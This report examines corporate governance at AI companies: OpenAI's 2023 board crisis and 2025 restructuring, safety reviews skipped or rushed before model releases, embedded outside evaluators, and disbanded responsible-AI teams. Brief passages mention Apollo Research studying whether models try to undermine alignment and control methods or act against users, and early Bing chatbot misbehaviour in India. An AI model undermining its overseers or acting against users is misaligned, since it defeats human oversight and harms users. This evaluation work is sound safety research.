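OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted far more capital than it could raise as a nonprofit, so it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors and give equity to staff. OpenAI gave the nonprofit's board control of the company and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

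The company's main legal duty was to carry out the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the nonprofit's principles. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, quoted a later operating agreement that gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

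OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. A majority of the directors could add or remove members, and the board was "answerable only to itself", according to *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft never got a seat on the nonprofit's board.

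Altman used this arrangement to reassure the public. In June 2023, he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

The board had six members that November. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, but they were only half the board, so they needed a vote from Brockman or Sutskever to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

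### From dismissal to reinstatement

On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Much of what is known about the next few days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later brought against the company. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from the testimony and exhibits.

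The board announced its decision the next day. According to OpenAI's statement (2023), the directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours.

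Over the weekend, other executives, industry leaders and hundreds of employees publicly supported Altman. He believed that the directors wanted him back, but on Sunday they announced that they stood by their decision. That night they chose Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Texts between Murati and Altman indicate that by then she had used her position as interim chief executive to rehire him. She described the talks to him as "directionally very bad" at about 2.30 on Monday morning.

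Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire every OpenAI employee into a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. More than 750 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to accept the offer. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed Altman's dismissal.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes Sutskever's testimony that the remaining board members had meanwhile met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's principles, since the 2019 announcement had mentioned merging with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a competitive race. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the merger, and it did not happen.

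On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Of the four members who had signed the dismissal, only D'Angelo was still on the board by March 2024.

### Staff, Microsoft and the board's silence

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but it still needed employees willing to work for his successor. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees in March 2019, so most of the 750 or more who signed the letter must have joined later, while the company was turning from research towards products. They had agreed in writing that the mission might cost them their stakes. But OpenAI had also recruited them with what it called "startup-like equity", which would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Some stakes became very valuable, and Brockman revealed at the trial that his was worth about $30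 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

There is no documentation of how far money influenced the people who signed the letter. They wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", and they could have believed this while also worrying about their shares. Sutskever complicates a purely financial explanation, because he voted to dismiss Altman even though he presumably already held a large stake. In May 2026 he valued his stake at about $7 billion.

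Microsoft made the staff's threat to quit believable. Researchers who leave an AI company usually lose access to the chips their work depends on, and few employers could supply enough chips for hundreds of people at once. Microsoft could, because it already supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that Microsoft had also invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Nadella's offer would have let employees leave together and keep the leaders they wanted. The board still had legal control of OpenAI, but the company might soon have had hardly any employees. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but in the end they did not let that happen.

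The directors also gave employees little reason to side with them. The staff heard only that Altman had not been candid, although the directors had plenty of material, including a 52-page document that Sutskever had written at their request. Murati had reportedly given Sutskever screenshots and records of text messages, and she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" for dismissing him.

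Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's support would have legitimised it, and that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost the dispute and may have wanted to share the blame, but her account points to a practical difficulty, since the directors could hardly publish their best evidence without exposing the executives who had provided it.

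While the board stayed silent, others gave their own accounts of what had happened. McCauley testified that others had told the board that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors also came under pressure. According to Fortune (2023), Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that December that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

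### The WilmerHale review and the trial testimony

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led the board to dismiss him. WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately gave the board's reasons. It found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did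 not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

This last finding doesn't imply that the directors were wrong, since a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't oblige it to. WilmerHale also did not find that Altman had been candid. But readers can't check the evidence behind the summary, and the committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board formed when Altman returned. The committee then expressed its "full confidence" in him.

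The main participants testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" by Altman involving honesty and candour, and said no single act was decisive. She also accused him of resisting the board's oversight and manipulating its procedures. Complaints to the board included his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and claims that he had misrepresented safety reviews.

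McCauley testified similarly by video (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had joined in 2018 and had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she thought could resist investor pressure. But the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She added that the directors increasingly doubted that their oversight was meaningful, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

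Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what his document called a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and said this was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He had nevertheless voted to bring Altman back, and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

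Murati agreed with much of the criticism but described the problem as one of management. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. But she called her concerns "completely management related". In testimony excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her issue was not safety but "Sam creating chaos". Her account is supported by a document dated September 2022, which she wrote more than a year before the dismissal, when she had no decision to defend. In that document, apparently shared with Altman, she complained of "constant panic" and of pressure to keep moving people and projects around.

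Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He spoke of misunderstandings and criticised how the directors handled his removal, ABC7 News reported.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Everyone except Altman describes a loss of trust, and nobody claims that the board dismissed him because a particular model was dangerous. The accounts differ on how far a loss of trust counts as a safety concern. Murati, who ran large parts of the company, saw Altman's inconsistency as a management problem. The outside directors relied on him for much of what they knew, so his inconsistency could stop them from overseeing safety or anything else. They wrote in their Sunday statement that his lack of transparency undermined their ability to supervise the company. WilmerHale's finding on safety is compatible with this, though it rules out the popular story that the directors had discovered a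 frightening new system.

All the witnesses to the events had a personal interest in them. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Altman was defending his job, and Sutskever now runs another AI company but still owns a large stake in OpenAI. They also testified two and a half years later. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits and former dean of Columbia Law School. He said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and should not accept unreliable information from one. He charged $1,500 an hour and based his opinion on facts that Musk's side asked him to assume.

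The court did not settle which account was right, so OpenAI's win neither supports the directors' accusations against Altman nor clears him of them. Musk, who founded the competing company xAI, had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict form shows that it answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

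### Ceremonial, defeated or mishandled

After Altman's return, the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Some critics would say the board's power had always been ceremonial, and that Altman mentioned it to reassure people who worried about how much control he had. Toner's account of the board's ordinary work gives this view some support. She learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT when she saw screenshots on Twitter, and said she wasn't surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed".

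The effort Altman's supporters put into changing the directors' minds, however, suggests that the board's power was more than ceremonial. The employees addressed their letter to the board. Altman and Nadella discussed with D'Angelo who might sit on it, and on Monday morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". They needed the directors to reverse the decision or leave, because nobody else had the authority to reinstate Altman. The 2019 paperwork also appears to have been meant seriously. While asking investors for money, OpenAI warned them in a purple box at the start of the documents that they might lose it for the sake of the mission.

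The evidence better fits the view that the board had real authority but lost a contest, after which different people held the same right to dismiss the chief executive. This account still has to explain why the directors lost so badly when two of the company's most senior executives, Murati and Sutskever, had shared their doubts. These two were best placed to persuade the staff, but both ended up signing the letter.

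The board's defeat was also partly predictable. OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2019 announcement that they would need billions of dollars for cloud computing and would have to attract talented people with equity. They knew that the company would come to depend on investors and well-paid staff, although they could not have known that almost all the staff would one day threaten to join one investor. They gave the board a legal defence against both groups but no practical defence, such as money of its own to keep the company running during a dispute.

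Perhaps the board simply used its power badly. WilmerHale's findings about haste and lack of warning support this, as does the employees' complaint about the process. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, attributes the failure to the directors' inability to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. The directors might have done better if, before acting, they had secured Murati's public support, prepared an explanation that did not expose their sources, and lined up a permanent successor.

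But if the directors had followed a more careful process and warned Altman and Microsoft, the two could have organised the job offer before the vote instead of after it. A fuller explanation might not have been enough either. Murati knew the reasons better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman back, because she thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Employees who shared her fear and knew less about his conduct would probably have made the same choice. Her support on the Friday might have prevented that risk.

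The most likely explanation combines the last two. The directors had real power, but it worked only if enough staff accepted its use, and they made that less likely by acting fast and explaining little. They seem not to have understood this when they voted, since WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company.

The case for decoupling is stronger in the period before the dismissal. The board was supposed to oversee OpenAI, but for at least a year it did so with poor information. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before he voted to do it. The outside directors knew they were badly informed and put up with it for a time, which makes this a tolerated gap. The dismissal was an attempt to close the gap and recouple the board's formal authority with the running of the company.

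### The new directors and the 2025 restructuring

Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023 but did not immediately get his board seat back. Bret Taylor chaired the new board, which also included D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI published the WilmerHale summary, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasised the new directors' experience of running global organisations and dealing with regulators. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a board committee on its mission and strategy.

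The hotline addressed one weakness exposed in November, the old board's reliance on a few executives who wanted to remain anonymous. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

Investors then sought changes to OpenAI's structure. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI argued that at this scale investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California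 reviewed the plans, and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) OpenAI agreed to a version in which the nonprofit kept control.

Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025 that the restructuring was complete. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose). The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

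The Foundation's formal powers are still considerable. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across both organisations and can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This power is more targeted than the one the old board used in 2023. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive has to risk the whole company to object to one decision. Holding back a product gives employees much less reason to leave. State officials have also become involved, so the directors no longer answer only to themselves.

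Not For Private Gain had objected that directors of a public benefit corporation by default have no duty to put the charitable mission ahead of investors' interests. The agreements with the two states partly met this objection by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. On other matters, the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, which the old operating agreement did not allow.

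The Foundation can replace the board of OpenAI Group, but when the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on that board. The eighth, safety committee chair Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A second director was due to move to the same role within a year. Even then, if the Foundation's board stayed at eight and decided by simple majority, replacing the company's board would need votes from at least three people who sat on it. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it should at least mean that the Foundation's directors hear more about the company than Toner did.

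A dispute could also be expensive for the Foundation. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion, so a fight that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. The old nonprofit also had a financial interest in any profits above the caps, but that money was remote. The new stake pays for the Foundation's work on health and on reducing risks from AI, which gives conscientious directors a reason to avoid a confrontation even if they own no shares.

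Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it lasted less than a week. The company still depends on its staff and on outside investors and compute suppliers, and the restructuring gave the Foundation no new protection if they threaten to leave again.

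## Safety reviews before release: written processes and reported exceptions

The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, was responsible for examining models before release. OpenAI's nonprofit board did not review models, though it could dismiss a chief executive who mishandled safety. Safety reviews are easier to check for decoupling than a boardroom crisis because they are supposed to happen repeatedly, each before a launch.

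### What the Deployment Safety Board was meant to do

In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that the two companies had agreed on "capability thresholds". A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff documented for the board which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence could include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product and its added safeguards.

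Microsoft called the board "joint" but did not name its members or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. Microsoft's paper dates the joint board's processes to 2021, but Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw later said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 technology Microsoft released, in early 2023. Both accounts could be true if the companies replaced the board but kept its processes. It is still unclear exactly which rules applied in 2022, when the first known exception occurred.

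Microsoft does not say in its description whether the joint board could block a release, though people at OpenAI seem to have treated its approval as necessary. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The joint board evidently did not approve everything automatically, but it is unclear from this account whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements anyway.

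The safety board might have missed dangers even if it had seen every model. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the tests were unreliable, the reviews would be a case of means-ends decoupling, however closely OpenAI followed the process.

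OpenAI later added other reviewers. Its December 2023 safety framework, quoted by ETV Bharat, created a Safety Advisory Group to review risk reports and send them to company leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. In 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay a launch, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board*.

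### Microsoft's early GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Kevin Roose reported these claims in *The New York Times* in June 2024, in a story reposted by JL (2024).

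Shaw initially denied the claims and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. Microsoft reversed its denial after the story appeared, and Shaw said Bing had run a "small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it approved it later. Microsoft has admitted the central facts, but the claim that the board did nothing to stop the wider release still rests on Kokotajlo's account.

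Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have encountered disturbing behavior from the chatbot months before it told Roose that it loved him. According to Semafor, Microsoft said at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models".

The danger was probably small. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk but that the company needed to "set strong precedents" for more powerful ones (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She was right to separate the risk of this model from the precedent for later ones. People can call the test low-risk now because they know how the model turned out, but a review is meant to establish that before the public uses the model.

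Microsoft ran the test, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's executives ignored their own rules, but it shows that the joint process depended on each company telling the other what it was deploying. Altman also failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and this was among the concerns that preceded his dismissal. When Microsoft described the safety board to the British government in 2023, it said the companies had used the review process for GPT-4 but did not mention that an early version had reached users first.

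### Murati and the disputed exemption

Mira Murati described an attempted exception at OpenAI. In a video deposition played at the Musk trial in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no.

Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, recounted the false statement but not Murati's response, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had skipped its review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported the rest of the testimony. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

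Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, so her account is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but it is still one side of a dispute. Altman has spoken generally of misunderstandings with the old board, and he might say the same here. It could have been an honest mistake, because somebody had to decide whether a new version of an existing model was capable enough to meet the thresholds for its own review. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence that Altman was wrong about the legal advice than that he was trying to avoid the board.

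### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which called for specialist human evaluators and outside auditors if the risks were high enough. That month OpenAI also promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had lowered the score, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024).

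In July, *The Washington Post* reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the story's three anonymous sources.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features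 for further safety work. According to DailyAI, OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had looked for faults in the model before release.

The company did carry out this review, unlike the one for the India test. None of the people quoted cited a rule requiring more than a week, and even the worried employees expected the model to pass. The more important question is whether a bad result could have changed the launch, and the fallback plan suggests that it could. The plan was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing the newer model. But a short schedule makes a bad result harder to recognise. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the findings, and subtle problems are the most likely to need that time.

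OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the preparedness representative said. Two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised security concerns. That delay is consistent with the promise, but it doesn't show how the company handled the launches in between.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case concerns published evidence of testing. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. The reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also agreed to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

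On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental", had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, but outside experts complained that it contained too little to judge the model's risks. Google took over a month to publish more detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

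Google's distinction between experimental and finished models is hard to reconcile with the White House promise, which covered public releases. Google had made the model available to paying subscribers immediately and to everyone else within days. An experimental model can harm people as easily as a finished one can, and a report published a month later cannot help them decide whether to use the model.

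The missing card shows only that Google was late to publish, not that it skipped the tests. The company's internal reviewers may have seen all the results before the launch, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, where the company could say that it had followed its process but employees revealed how rushed the testing had been.

### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

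Companies can make their reviews more credible by letting outsiders conduct some of them. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, for example, because the incident arose much earlier in development. To study such incidents, evaluators need to work inside the company and talk to its staff.

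OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said he was told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

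OpenAI, by contrast, said that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

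The researchers did not all report the same reason for their firing. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also denied leaking concerns to *The Information* about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

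The two sides haven't published enough to show which account is right. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow him to share. Finding out would require the rules, the messages and any instructions he received about METR. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of these private, but because it has refused to describe the violations even in general terms, its remaining staff have to guess where the limits are. The researchers wrote that their dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". If that is true, evaluators will learn less, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

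The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes. The assessors can publish independently, but only within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

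Apollo and Transluce are working inside OpenAI on different terms. Apollo has six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them. They will look at training, evaluations and use within the company, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

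On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilots but concludes that they fall short of that pledge. He thinks they plausibly meet the company's commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later that month. If OpenAI widens access after the pilots, it will have met the September pledge late. If it treats the accord as the only standard, it will have replaced a demanding promise with an easier one, much as it did when it restated its compute pledge.

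The limits on Apollo's access could also affect its findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether the company's safeguards would detect such behavior. Apollo's right to describe these limits matters because readers could otherwise assume it had looked for problems and found none.

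### When exceptions amount to decoupling

People can read a caught exception as proof that a process works or that it nearly failed, and what caught it helps show which reading is right. At OpenAI the rule held, but the process around it was weak because the review depended on Murati doubting her boss, knowing whom to ask and having the authority to insist. A junior manager might have had none of these. If OpenAI's systems had blocked deployment until someone recorded the board's approval, Altman's statement about the lawyers would have made no difference.

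The India test reflects worse on the review process because the review came only after the model had reached users. A late review can still be useful if it leads to a correction, such as a technical block on unapproved deployments, but none of the published accounts describes either company making one in response. Shaw's initial denial in 2024 suggests that Microsoft's spokesman could not readily find out which model the company had tested two years earlier.

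No particular number of exceptions per release marks where decoupling begins, and exceptions are hard to count. GPT-4 did eventually get its review, so counting by model gives no missed reviews, while counting by deployment gives at least one. GPT-4o was tested on schedule, but with little time for the tests. Nobody outside the companies knows how many reviews took place. Microsoft, for example, mentioned only "several frontier models".

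A record with no skipped reviews would be weak evidence that a company always does them, because companies release few frontier models. If a company skipped one review in seven at random, it would have a (6/7)²⁰ chance, or about 5%, of completing 20 releases without skipping any. Twenty consecutive reviews would therefore make a skip rate that high unlikely, but a rate of one in 20 would remain quite plausible.

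Exceptions are also unlikely to be random. A company that reviews 19 minor updates and skips the one model it is racing to launch has an exception rate of only 5%, but its review process has failed where it was most needed. The term "decoupling" would be justified if exceptions kept occurring at important launches and managers who knew about them changed nothing. Two or three such cases in a row would be stronger evidence than more cases scattered among minor releases.

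For OpenAI and Microsoft, the public record shows one confirmed breach, one exemption that Murati prevented, and one review that OpenAI rushed and admitted it should not repeat. These cases suggest that people could bypass or hurry the process when a product was waiting, but they don't show that the companies routinely released models without regard to it. Google's late report concerned its most capable model, but a single delay is not enough to establish a lasting gap.

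## Disbanded responsible-AI teams: whether the work survived

Between 2022 and 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI closed or split up six teams whose job was to make the company's technology safer or keep it in line with stated principles. Some looked for harms in products, while others prepared for more powerful AI or explained the company's mission to its staff. The companies mostly said that others would continue the work. Outsiders can partly check this from staff numbers, reporting lines, authority over launches, publications and departures, but the evidence is thin for most of the teams.

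Disbanding a responsible-AI team creates a gap between formal structure and practice if the company keeps the principles the team applied but no longer has anyone to apply them. Closing a team openly does not in itself create a gap, because the formal structure disappears along with the practice.

### Six closures from 2022 to 2026

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Facebook (now Meta), set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to find and deal with "potential harms to society in all that we build". The team examined new products and updates with help from users, academics and outside privacy specialists. Stewart praised its work in a blog post in 2021, but Meta closed the team in September 2022. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) links the closure to cost-cutting. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going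 public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims.

Meta's Responsible AI team worked on problems such as bias in the company's models. In November 2023, the news site The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team and moving most of its members to the group that built generative AI products. Meta said those members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

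Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects for compliance with the AI Principles, as the first stage of the internal process that Google described in 2018. In January 2024 its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the team, and Google moved 90% of the team to its trust and safety group while the other 10% stayed, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, adds that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the same month, shortly after Google's chief executive had put responsible AI development first among the company's priorities for the year.

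OpenAI closed two teams besides the Superalignment team. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that other teams would absorb his staff. Altman had announced the other team, Mission Alignment, on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

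The other closure, of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, is the best documented.

| Team | Task | Size | Closed or split | Company's explanation | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Finding possible harms in new and updated products | About 24 | September 2022 | No specific reason known; Meta was cutting costs | Most to other jobs at Meta, with no guarantee for the rest |
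| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helping product staff apply the company's AI principles | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | 6 March 2023 | More of the work would happen in product teams | Most to other parts of Microsoft in October 2022; the rest laid off |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Reducing harms from Meta's AI systems | Unclear | November 2023 | Staff would support the work from other groups | Most to generative AI products, others to AI infrastructure |
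| Google, Responsible Innovation | Reviewing projects under the AI Principles | Unclear | January 2024 | Reorganisation | 90% to trust and safety |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Unclear | October 2024 | Other teams would absorb the work | Other teams, or out of the company |
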